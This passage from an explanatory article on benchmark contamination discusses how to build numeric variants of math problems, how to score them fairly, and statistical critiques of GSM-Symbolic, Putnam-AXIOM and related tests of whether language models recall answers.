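An easier change keeps the two E's but arranges the letters in a circle. Treating EE as a block still works, and the answer becomes (L − 3)/(L − 1). The length again matters because at eight letters the correct answer is 5/7, which a solver who only remembers the original would also give. At nine letters the correct answer is 3/4. A solver who gives the share of letters that are not E gets 7/9, but so does one who overlooks the word "circle" and correctly solves the problem for a row. These two mistakes give the same answer at every length, so if a model replies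 7/9, testers also need the three-E variant to tell which mistake it made.

### Exercises that separate pupils' mistakes

Researchers in education were choosing numbers in this way long before language models. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) set out to explain why a pupil makes a mistake. Their approach, BUGGY, treated a systematic error as a small change to a correct procedure. According to Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) in *MalruleLib*, these altered procedures could predict a pupil's future mistakes and generate exercises to diagnose them.

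One common error in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. A pupil who does this gets 32 for 76 − 48 instead of 28. This method gives a wrong answer only when the exercise requires borrowing. If the units digits in a two-digit subtraction are random, no borrowing is needed 55% of the time, and the pupil gets the right answer. It takes eight such exercises to bring the chance of missing the error below 1%, while a single exercise that requires borrowing reveals it.

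*Evaluating the Characteristics of Diagnostic Items for Bridging Errors in Multi-Digit Subtraction* (2020) studied exercises designed to bring out specific errors. It starts from the premise that what a teacher can learn from an error depends on the exercise.

*MalruleLib* implements this idea in software. Chen and colleagues collected 101 documented wrong procedures from 67 sources and wrote each one as a program, alongside a program for the correct method. The library has 498 templates, with conditions that ensure the wrong procedure gives a wrong answer. For subtraction, it builds the numbers digit by digit so that the intended column requires borrowing.

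Making a wrong procedure fail is not the same as making it recognizable. One procedure in the library borrows ten for a column but forgets to reduce the next digit by one. Compare it with taking the smaller digit from the larger on two of the library's own examples:

| Procedure | 408 − 384 | 561 − 526 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 35 |
| Borrowing without reducing the next digit | 124 | 45 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 184 | 45 |

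The three procedures give three different answers to the first exercise. On the second, the two wrong procedures give the same wrong answer, so the answer reveals an error but not which one. This happens whenever the two digits in the borrowing column differ by 5, because 10 + 1 − 6 and 6 − 1 are both 5. Of the 45 pairs of digits that require borrowing, five differ by 5, so a writer who checks only that borrowing occurs will write such an exercise about one time in nine.

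### Where to find the rival methods

A list of wrong methods drawn up from imagination will miss some that solvers really use. Brown and Van Lehn, in their 1980 paper on repair theory, say that BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY had analysed thousands of students' work and produced an extensive catalogue of precisely defined subtraction errors. Such catalogues are a convenient starting point for school mathematics, though language models may not make the same mistakes as children.

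A rival method is a wrong method that gets the original problem right, so for models, the natural place to find one is in solutions that reach the correct answer by invalid reasoning. The 22 numerical coincidences that Mang and colleagues found are candidates. The test writer replaces the numbers in the model's solution with variables to get a formula to test.

Wrong answers on earlier variants can also suggest a rival method, but a single wrong answer usually fits several methods. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built to generate different lines of reasoning that lead to the same wrong answer. In one of its problems, Julia buys a package of spoons. Her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3 to taste her stew, and she has 12 left when she sets the table. The package must have held 12 − 5 + 3 = 10 spoons, but the recorded student answer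 is 4.

That student may have subtracted both numbers, since 12 − 5 − 3 = 4. Dividing 12 by 3 also gives 4. If Julia has 15 spoons left instead, the correct answer is 13, subtracting both numbers gives 7, and dividing by 3 gives 5. The test writer should therefore treat a formula inferred from old errors as a guess, and use it to predict the model's answers to new variants before testing the model on them.

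Evidence suggests that telling a language model to follow the wrong method is an unreliable way to work out these predicted answers. Chen and colleagues described a misconception to three models with between 70 and 120 billion parameters and asked them to apply it. On average, the models gave the answer the misconception leads to only 47.5% of the time.

A few lines of code will apply a wrong rule every time, which a language model may not do even when told to. Ikram and colleagues gave models a student's flawed reasoning with the final answer removed and told them to continue it without correcting the mistake. With no examples to follow, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%.

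## Scoring the variants and testing whether a drop is real

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and noticeably fewer of the variants. It may have recalled some of the original answers. But the variants may also be harder, the model may have been lucky on the originals, or the scoring rule may produce a drop whatever the model does.

### Five scores from the same answers

Testers turn the answers into a score in several ways:

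- Mean accuracy over variants is the share of all answers to variants that are correct.
- All-variants-correct is the share of problems on which the model gets every variant right.
- Functional accuracy also requires the original, so it is the share of problems solved in the original form and in every snapshot. Srivastava and colleagues score their version of MATH this way.
- The reasoning gap is the percentage fall from accuracy on the originals to functional accuracy.
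- The count of losses is the number of problems that the model solved originally but failed when varied.

The table applies these rules to three imaginary models, each with 100 problems and three snapshots. All of them solve 90 originals.

| Imaginary model | Mean accuracy over variants | All variants correct | Functional accuracy | Reasoning gap | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on one answer in ten, whatever the problem | 90% | 72.9% | 65.6% | 27.1% | 24.4 |
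| Always solves 90 problems, never the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| Always solves 70, recalls the answers to 20, never solves 10 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 22.2% | 20 |

The model that slips has a larger reasoning gap than the model that recalled 20 answers, even though it has memorized nothing and new numbers don't affect it. Functional accuracy requires four correct answers in a row, and a model that is right 90% of the time has a 0.9⁴ = 65.6% chance of that, a relative drop of 27%.

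If every problem is equally hard and errors are independent, a model with accuracy p has a reasoning gap of 1 − p^k after k snapshots. With three snapshots, the gap is 14% for a model with 95% accuracy, 49% at 80% and 88% at 50%. A weak model will therefore tend to show a larger gap than a strong one even if neither has memorized anything.

The formula also predicts that the gap keeps growing as snapshots are added. At 90% accuracy, it would rise from 27% with three snapshots to 41% with five. Srivastava and colleagues reported that their gap hardly changed after the third snapshot, so independent slips can't fully explain their results. Their models must have failed repeatedly on some problems and passed repeatedly on others. Recall would produce this pattern, but so would templates whose new numbers make a problem much harder.

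Mean accuracy has no such bias, but it can't distinguish the model that slips on everything from the one that reliably solves 90 problems. A tester who wants to measure consistency can keep the strict rule and add a baseline by asking each original problem four times and counting the problems with four correct answers. The slipping model scores 65.6% on this baseline, the same as its functional accuracy, so changing the problems made no difference. The model that recalls answers scores 90% on the baseline and 70% with variants.

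### Varying only the problems a model solved

Some studies make variants only of problems that the model has already solved, which creates another artificial drop. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem in a set of 100 solves about 80 originals. If the tester varies only those 80, the model solves about 64 of the variants, and its accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 80%. This is regression to the mean. The model was lucky on some of the 80 problems it solved, and that luck does not carry over to the next attempt. The model would also solve about 16 of the 20 problems it had failed, but the tester leaves those out.

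Barker and colleagues selected problems in this way for their numeric remapping. GPT-OSS-120B would probably have missed some of the originals on a second attempt, so the new numbers probably did not cause all of its errors on the variants. Without repeated runs, we can't say how many they caused.

To avoid this, the tester can vary every problem and count both losses (problems solved originally but failed when varied) and gains (the reverse). If renumbering has no effect, the two should be about equal. A split at least as uneven as 15 losses to 5 gains, in either direction, would happen by chance about 4% of the time, while one at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would happen about 70% of the time. A paper that reports only the 15 losses leaves out the number of gains needed to tell these cases apart.

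### What GSM-Symbolic reported

GSM-Symbolic is a good test case because several teams have argued over its statistics. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues used it to test 25 models, from small open ones such as Gemma-2B to OpenAI's o1-preview. They divided the 5,000 variants into 50 sets, each containing one variant of each of the 100 original problems, so every model had 50 scores to compare with its single score on the originals. The models saw eight worked examples before each question. Nearly all used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next piece of text.

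Scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the difference was about 15 points. The paper also reports that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than they typically did on the variants, and suggests that contamination might be the reason.

To see which changes mattered, the researchers made versions with only new names, only new numbers, or both. When only the names changed, scores still varied, but each model's score on the original problems was near the middle of the range. New numbers lowered the scores and made them vary more, and changing both generally lowered them further.

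Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as support for the hypothesis that language models match each question to solution steps seen in training instead of reasoning logically. The difference between changing names and changing numbers fits that hypothesis, since a remembered answer is still correct when only the names change. But it also fits a model that sets up every problem correctly and makes more arithmetic mistakes when the numbers are larger.

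### How much spread to expect by chance

The paper treats the variation between sets as a surprise, on the grounds that the steps needed to solve a problem stay the same. Whether it is surprising depends on how much variation chance alone would produce. For N independent questions, each with a probability p of a correct answer, the standard deviation of the number correct is

√(N × p × (1 − p)).

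With 100 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of the score is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so scores on 50 sets could span 18 points by chance.

The standard deviation of four points is a maximum, because it assumes that all the questions are equally hard. If a model always solves half of them and has a 60% chance of solving each of the rest, its average is still 80%, but only the second half adds variation, and the standard deviation falls to 3.5 points. If it always solves the same 80 questions and never solves the other 20, the standard deviation is zero.

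Here are some of the published figures next to this maximum:

| Model | Originals | Mean of the 50 sets | Standard deviation between sets | Maximum for independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 3.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
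| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |

The observed spread is below the maximum for all 25 models. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) made this argument soon after GSM-Symbolic appeared and concluded that the variation is to be expected. They attribute the lower spread to differences in difficulty between templates.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that an ideal reasoner would not vary, since it would solve a given problem every time or never. For Gemma2-9B, they showed that solving an original did not guarantee solving a version with new names and the same numbers. This comparison is useful because it rules out larger numbers as the cause of the failures, but it shows only that the model is inconsistent, which nobody disputes. Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into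 two steps, turning the text into operations and carrying them out, and count only the first as reasoning. We can't tell from the spread between sets which step went wrong.

The two teams also disagree about why scores vary more on harder problems. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses to each problem, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell to 44.8% and its standard deviation rose from 3.4 to 6.3 points. They suggested that pattern matching was becoming harder. Ivanova and colleagues answered that the variance depends on p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. This is largest when p is one half, so the spread has to grow as accuracy falls towards 50%. That explains why the spread grew but not why it reached 6.3 points, because the standard deviation for 100 independent questions can't exceed 5 points. Perhaps the harder sets had fewer than 100 questions, although the paper gives the same number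 for every version.

### Comparing one score with fifty

The claim that accuracy dropped needs a different test. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 scores differed from a fixed value, here the score on the original problems. They reported significant differences for most of the models they displayed.

The weakness of this test is that it ignores chance variation in the score on the originals, which comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3-mini scored 85% on the originals and averaged 80.7% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points between sets. The average of 50 such sets has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so the t-test puts the original score about ten standard errors above it. If we treat the originals as one more set of 100 questions, 85% is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and about one set in 14 would score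 at least that high.

Ivanova and colleagues compared the two accuracies with Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both. At the usual 5% level, three of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1) did significantly worse on the variants, one (Llama3-8b) did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

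Two of those four significant results, the largest drop and the largest gain, probably come from errors in the published table. The table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same mean and standard deviation on the variants, 25.6% and 3.25 points, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version also share a mean and standard deviation. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reports new runs in which Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, and Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4% instead of improving.

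A small drop in many models can be convincing even when no single result is. Ivanova and colleagues picked two groups of seven models, with one from each family to keep them reasonably independent. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they are mostly in the same direction. The decline in the group with the largest models was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, and the evidence from the group with the smallest models was weaker.

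Even results from unrelated models aren't fully independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to have easier numbers than the variants, all the models' scores will tend to drop on the variants.

The usual formula for error bars can also be inaccurate with this few questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula gives error bars that are too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case where a model answers all 100 questions correctly, it gives an error bar of zero. Ivanova and colleagues used Wilson intervals, which avoid this problem.

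### Allowing for differences between templates

Fisher's test ignores the link between a variant and its original. Ivanova and colleagues had to use it because they only had average scores. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* uses its own runs of 20 of the 25 models, so it has each of those models' answers to every question. It leaves out OpenAI's four models and one that the researchers couldn't get to work.

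Those answers are far from independent. If a model can't solve one problem, it may fail all 50 variants, and counting them as 50 separate failures exaggerates how much we know. The researchers used a mixed model, a type of regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + u + b × V

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their logarithm. V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. Each template has its own u, shared by the original and its 50 variants, so b measures how much the odds change when the same problem appears as a variant. The paper reports this as an odds ratio, e^b.

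For Phi-2, the odds ratio is 0.23. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem in its original form (odds of 1 to 1), it would have a 19% chance of solving a variant (odds of 0.23 to 1). Differences between templates affect the odds much more. The model's odds of success on a template one standard deviation easier than average are about 12 times its odds on an average template.

To find out how precise b is, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and kept all the answers for each one drawn. They refitted the regression and repeated this 2,000 times for each language model. If nearly all the estimates of b fall below zero, the drop probably doesn't depend on a few unusual templates.

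Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, and all eight did worse on the variants. An earlier analysis, which fitted the regression only once for each model, had flagged two more. But 20 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if the variants had no effect on any model. After the researchers applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests, only Phi-2's drop was still significant.

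The other 19 models may still have had a drop. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. Every statistically significant drop was at least 6.9 points, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop of 7.1 points was not significant. With only 100 originals, the test is too weak to detect a drop of three or four points, and generating more variants from the same templates would hardly help.

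### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants also contain larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a child has building blocks, stuffed animals, stacking rings and bouncy balls, and the problem gives the total and asks for the number of bouncy balls. The original has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), the critique's conference version, points out that the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can never generate the original numbers or anything close to them.

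Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect of number size by giving two small models plain additions and modelling how accuracy falls with the number of digits. They then calculated the chance of getting all three operations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original, a difference of 4.5 points. The model's total drop in the GSM-Symbolic paper was 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. This is one template, and the printed example may not be typical, so the result shows only that number size could explain much of a drop.

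*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* compares all the whole numbers written as digits in the original questions with those in the variants. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is 0.12, so at some cut-off the share of numbers at or below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. The paper gives this a p-value below 0.001, but the test appears to treat numbers from 50 variants of one template as independent, a mistake the rest of the analysis avoids. The gap still describes these questions, even if the p-value is unreliable.

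The paper says this contradicts the claim by Mirzadeh and colleagues that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. The measurements differ slightly, since that claim was about the number of digits in the answers, while the re-analysis used the numbers in the questions.

To separate the effect of larger numbers from the effect of being a variant, the researchers scored each question's number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The toy problem's original numbers, 31, 8, 9 and 62, give 5.1. A variant with 50, 60, 70 and a total of 300 gives 7.8. They added this score to the regression, where each extra unit multiplies Phi-2's odds of a correct answer by 0.76. The increase from 5.1 to 7.8 alone therefore cuts the odds by about half.

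Here are the eight models with a significant drop, before and after this adjustment:

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio (p-value) | Odds ratio adjusted for number size (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
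| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |

Four models lose significance, but their drops don't all disappear. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moves much closer to 1, which would mean no effect, so number size probably explains a good part of its drop. Gemma-2b's odds ratio only moves from 0.42 to 0.49, and it loses significance mainly because it was already close to the threshold. Larger numbers explain essentially none of the drop for Gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B.

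### Letting a program do the arithmetic

Letting a program do the calculation rules out arithmetic slips more directly. The researchers rewrote the eight worked examples so that the models would answer with a short Python function, which an interpreter then ran. They tried two versions of this code prompt. They also tried two prompts in ordinary language, one with reworded solutions and one that listed the given quantities before solving.

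These are the changes in accuracy from originals to variants, in percentage points:

| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Quantities listed | Code | Code, quantities listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | −7.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma-2b | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
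| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5 | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma-7b-it | −8.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Average | −9.2 | −4.0 | −3.2 | +0.4 | −1.3 |

The clearest result is from Phi-2, whose accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6% when it wrote code, while its accuracy on the originals barely changed. Without code, it evidently could set up most of the renumbered problems but made arithmetic mistakes. With both code prompts, number size no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight models.

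The other models' results are harder to interpret, because rewording the prompt without giving any help with arithmetic cut the average drop by more than half. Phi-3.5-mini's drop nearly disappeared, mostly because its accuracy on the originals fell from 87% to 73%, while its accuracy on the variants fell from 79.4% to 72.8%. The familiar wording may have helped it recall solutions, or it may just be sensitive to format. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer to the reworded prompts.

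Regression to the mean also plays a part. The researchers tried the new prompts only on the eight models with significant drops under the original prompt. Luck probably inflated some of those drops, which would have shrunk on any second measurement. Testing the other 12 models in the same way would have shown how large this effect was.

The paper suggests a different cause for most of these models, such as trouble keeping track of quantities for Gemma-2b and learned patterns for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral. These explanations are reasonable, and the paper presents them as hypotheses. They rest on one set of 100 original problems and on p-values that the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. All the models are older, open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so we can learn little about current systems from these results.

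### Separating arithmetic errors from logical ones

Prompting a model to write code changes the task as well as what does the arithmetic. A tester can instead keep the task the same and check the equations in the model's solution. If a model writes 300 − (50 + 60 + 70) = 130 for the toy problem, it has made an arithmetic error, because the expression is right and equals 120. If it writes 300 − (50 + 60) = 190, it has made a logical error, because the arithmetic is right but the expression leaves out the 70.

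Mirzadeh and colleagues did half of this for Gemma2-9B-it. They extracted the equations from its solutions and found that the two sides of an equation matched in 98.9% of cases on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. They concluded that arithmetic errors were unlikely to explain large drops. But small error rates add up over several steps. If a typical solution has four equations and any mistake spoils the answer, 95.7% of solutions would be free of arithmetic errors on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a difference of 2.3 points. The model's score dropped by 7.9 points in their results and 3.4 in the re-run, so arithmetic errors might account for under a third of the first drop or about two-thirds of the second.

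Larger numbers can also make a model's logic worse. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) studied this with GSM-Ranges, which puts much larger numbers into GSM8K problems. Their stated aim was to assess logical and arithmetic errors separately. According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, they found that handing the calculation to an external tool may not be enough, because larger values often damage the reasoning itself. The code-prompt results are compatible with this finding, since they involve the more modest numbers of GSM-Symbolic. But a drop that remains when the model has a calculator is not necessarily a sign of recall. The model might also fail to set up problems with unusually large numbers, even if it has never seen them in any form.

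### What is left of the original claim

These data do not show that language models do not reason logically, since arithmetic slips, larger numbers and recall can all lower the scores. The spread between sets is no larger than chance would produce. There is better evidence that models tend to do worse on the variants, as 19 of 20 did when a second team ran them, but most dropped by only a few points, and the larger numbers account for part of the drop.

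The strongest models of 2024 showed little or no drop. GPT-4o scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants, and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants. Separately, Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added an irrelevant clause, and Ivanova and colleagues found those drops significant for every model.

### A procedure for a new test

A test that avoids these problems needs more work on the originals than on the variants:

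1. Choose ranges that include the original values, and draw numbers of similar size from them. For the toy problem, Ivanova and colleagues suggest a total between 10 and 100 and between 4 and 40 bouncy balls. Compare the numbers in the finished questions and in the answers with those in the originals before testing any model.
2. Write more templates instead of more variants per template. The scores in GSM-Symbolic typically had a standard deviation of about 3 points per 100 questions. At that rate, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop at the 5% level takes about 280 templates.
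3. Vary every problem, including the ones the model failed, and run each original as many times as it has variants. Greedy decoding gives the same answer each time, so turn on random sampling for both originals and variants. Then apply the same scoring rule to the repeated originals and to the variants.
4. Calculate the drop for each template and average the results. To get an error bar, draw whole templates at random with replacement, recalculate the average, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the range to report. If the test covers many models, correct for that as well.
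5. Repeat the whole comparison with a calculator, on originals and variants alike. Add a condition with the same prompt format but no calculator, because a change of format alone can shrink a drop.

Step 3 reduces the luck of a single run, but every run of the original toy problem uses the same numbers, such as 62 toys, and those may happen to be easy. Only more templates can average out this second kind of luck.

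## Detecting recalled answers

In a problem from the 2011 Putnam competition, a yearly mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, contestants must count the points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of grid path, called a growing spiral. The answer is 10,053. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) replaces 2011 with 4680, which changes the answer to 23,398. A model that has memorized 10,053 but can't derive it will get the variant wrong.

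Memory can also help a model in a way that changing the numbers doesn't reveal. The published solution shows that the excluded points lie on five lines at the edge of the grid and counts them as 2012 + 2011 + 2011 + 2010 + 2009, which is 5N − 2 with N in place of 2011. A model that remembers only this last step can substitute 4680 for N and get 23,398 without working out why those points are the ones to exclude.

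A model might recall an answer or a procedure, and changing the numbers in a problem detects only a recalled answer. Such a change is usually what *MATH-Perturb* (2025) calls a simple perturbation, meaning that the original solution steps still work. A model that remembers the procedure can therefore still solve the altered problem.

### Counting how often the old answer returns

A model can fail a variant for many reasons, including larger numbers and bad luck. If it relies on a remembered answer, though, its wrong answers should often match the answer to the original problem. Counting these matches is more informative than measuring the drop in accuracy.

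*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test of this kind called NumEdit. It uses grade-school problems that a model can solve at least once in ten attempts without writing any reasoning. A program slightly changes one number in the question, skipping years, ordinals and fractions. A model that relies on memory may still give the original answer. Each problem also gets a paraphrase, which shows whether new wording alone causes errors.

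If the change is small, a recalled answer can look the same as an arithmetic mistake. For example, if the original adds 5 and 3 and the variant adds 5 and 4, a model that answers 8 may have recalled the original answer or miscounted by one. A bigger change makes this coincidence less likely.

For *GeoLaux* (2025), a geometry benchmark, researchers had Gemini 3 Pro change the numbers in 159 of the shorter calculation problems, and people checked every variant. Scores did not change significantly, and the tested models almost never gave the original answers. This is strong evidence that the models were not recalling answers. The paper calls it strong evidence of genuine reasoning, but a model that had memorized how to solve each problem would also have passed.

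"Almost never" is easy to interpret, but a rate of 5% or 10% would need a baseline, because some wrong answers will match the original answer by chance. One way to get a baseline is to write two variants of each problem, A and B, and count how often the model gives B's answer to A. Nobody has published B, so those matches can't come from memory. If the model gives the original answer to A much more often than it gives B's, recall is a likely explanation, provided that no rival method also leads to the original answer.

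*MatheMagic* (2025) shows why that last condition matters. It changes the rules of arithmetic, gives the model examples of the new rules, and counts how often the model's answer would be correct under the ordinary ones. Even the strongest models tested gave such answers more often than chance would predict. The paper describes this as reliance on memorized knowledge, but a model that failed to work out the new rules and calculated with the ordinary ones would give the same answers without recalling any of them.

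The count also depends on how many replies the scoring program can read. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave the most ordinary-arithmetic answers when it saw 32 examples. Its formatting errors were also lowest then, at 22.4%, compared with 64.0% when it saw no examples. Some of the apparent increase in recall may therefore be due to the program being able to read more of the answers.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* suggests that learned patterns explain why Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral are less accurate on GSM-Symbolic. Counting how often these models give the original problem's answer to an altered version would also test this suggestion, but only partly, because a learned pattern can be a procedure as well as a remembered answer.

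### The functional version of MATH

In early 2024, Srivastava and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B on their functional version of MATH, which covered 2,060 of the 5,000 problems. GPT-4 solved 1,299 problems in their original form but only 541 of those in all three snapshots as well, a reasoning gap of 58.35%. This was the smallest gap among the models tested, and the largest was 80.31%.

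Excluding the 239 problems that the researchers could not vary, GPT-4 solved 302 of roughly 1,060, a gap of about 72%. It therefore did worse on the problems that changed than the published figure suggests.

Lucky successes on the originals and harder arithmetic in the variants could account for part of this gap, so we can't treat all of it as recall. Requiring success on all three snapshots may not have added much to the gap, since it was already close to its final value with one snapshot.

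The simple prompts are another reason for caution. The researchers showed the models a few examples but did not use methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 solved only 26% of the originals this way, whereas Gulati and colleagues cite a score of 87.9% for a system in which several GPT-4 agents work together. A model that answers without working through the problem has little to rely on except memory and quick estimates. Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompting to reduce the gaps, so the results describe how those models performed with simple prompts.

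The gap also grew with problem difficulty. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that models rely more on memorization to solve harder problems. That may be true, but under this scoring rule harder problems would show larger gaps even without memorization.

Another sign of recall was that some models' answers matched errors in the benchmark's answer key. For example, one entry omits the solution x = −2 for √(3x + 6) = x + 2, and another includes the words "square inches" although the question doesn't ask for them. The matches disappeared on corrected variants. Repeating an unusual error from the key is good evidence of recall, but omitting a solution is weaker evidence because solvers often overlook one.

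### Putnam-AXIOM

Gulati and colleagues collected 522 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2023 and wrote programs that generate variations of 100 of them. They ran five trials, each with a new set of variations and the same 100 originals.

| Model | Originals | Variations | Drop in points | Drop relative to originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 51% | 43% | 8 | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 24% | 9 | 27.3% |
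| GPT-4o | 30% | 22% | 8 | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 27% | 1 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 19% | 7% | 12 | 63.2% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 18% | 14% | 4 | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 7% | −1 | −16.7% |

Of the 21 models in the full table, 18 did worse on the variations, two did equally well and one did better. The average drop was 4.5 points.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger drop for o1-preview, 19.6 points from 41.9%. That starting score is for all 522 problems, and the drop does not match the table, which compares the original and altered forms of the same 100 problems. The text also reports drops of 36% for GPT-4o and 37.5% for the 32B DeepSeek model, which seem to come from dividing the drop in points by the variation score instead of the original score.

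According to the abstract, the 95% confidence intervals for the original problems and the variations do not overlap for ten models. These intervals reflect only the variation across five trials on the same 100 problems. As an estimate of performance on Putnam problems in general, a score of 51% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

The type of variation matters more for detecting recall. Only 37 of the 100 variations change the constants. The other 63 rename the variables and reword the question without changing the answer. A model that had memorized all 100 original answers but couldn't do any mathematics would score 100% on the originals and could score 63% on the variations. The table combines the two types, so it doesn't show whether models failed because of the new constants or the new wording.

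Gulati and colleagues also simulated contamination by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variations. The gap grew from 11 points to 47, which confirms that the variations can detect a model that has memorized the originals.

The model solved only 33 of the 100 altered questions, which also suggests that its memory depended on the wording. If it had recalled answers to these questions as reliably as to the originals, it would have solved about 80% of the 63 whose answers were unchanged, or 50 questions, even if it had failed the other 37.

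### Several variants of each AMC and AIME problem

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's benchmark scores even when the rewards are random or favor wrong answers. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) examined whether such gains reflect better reasoning. They created up to five variants each for 86 of the 100 problems in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a 2023 set from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC); they could not vary the other 14.

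The loose score is the mean accuracy over the variants, and the strict score is the share of problems for which a model gets every variant right. The table shows results for an untuned model, two smaller models tuned by reinforcement learning, and two of the strongest models tested. In the model names, "7B" and "32B" mean 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Model | AMC 2023: original | Loose | Strict | AIME 2025: original | Loose | Strict |
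|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B (untuned) | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 32.7% | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% | 37.3% | 32.2% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 96.4% | 81.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% |
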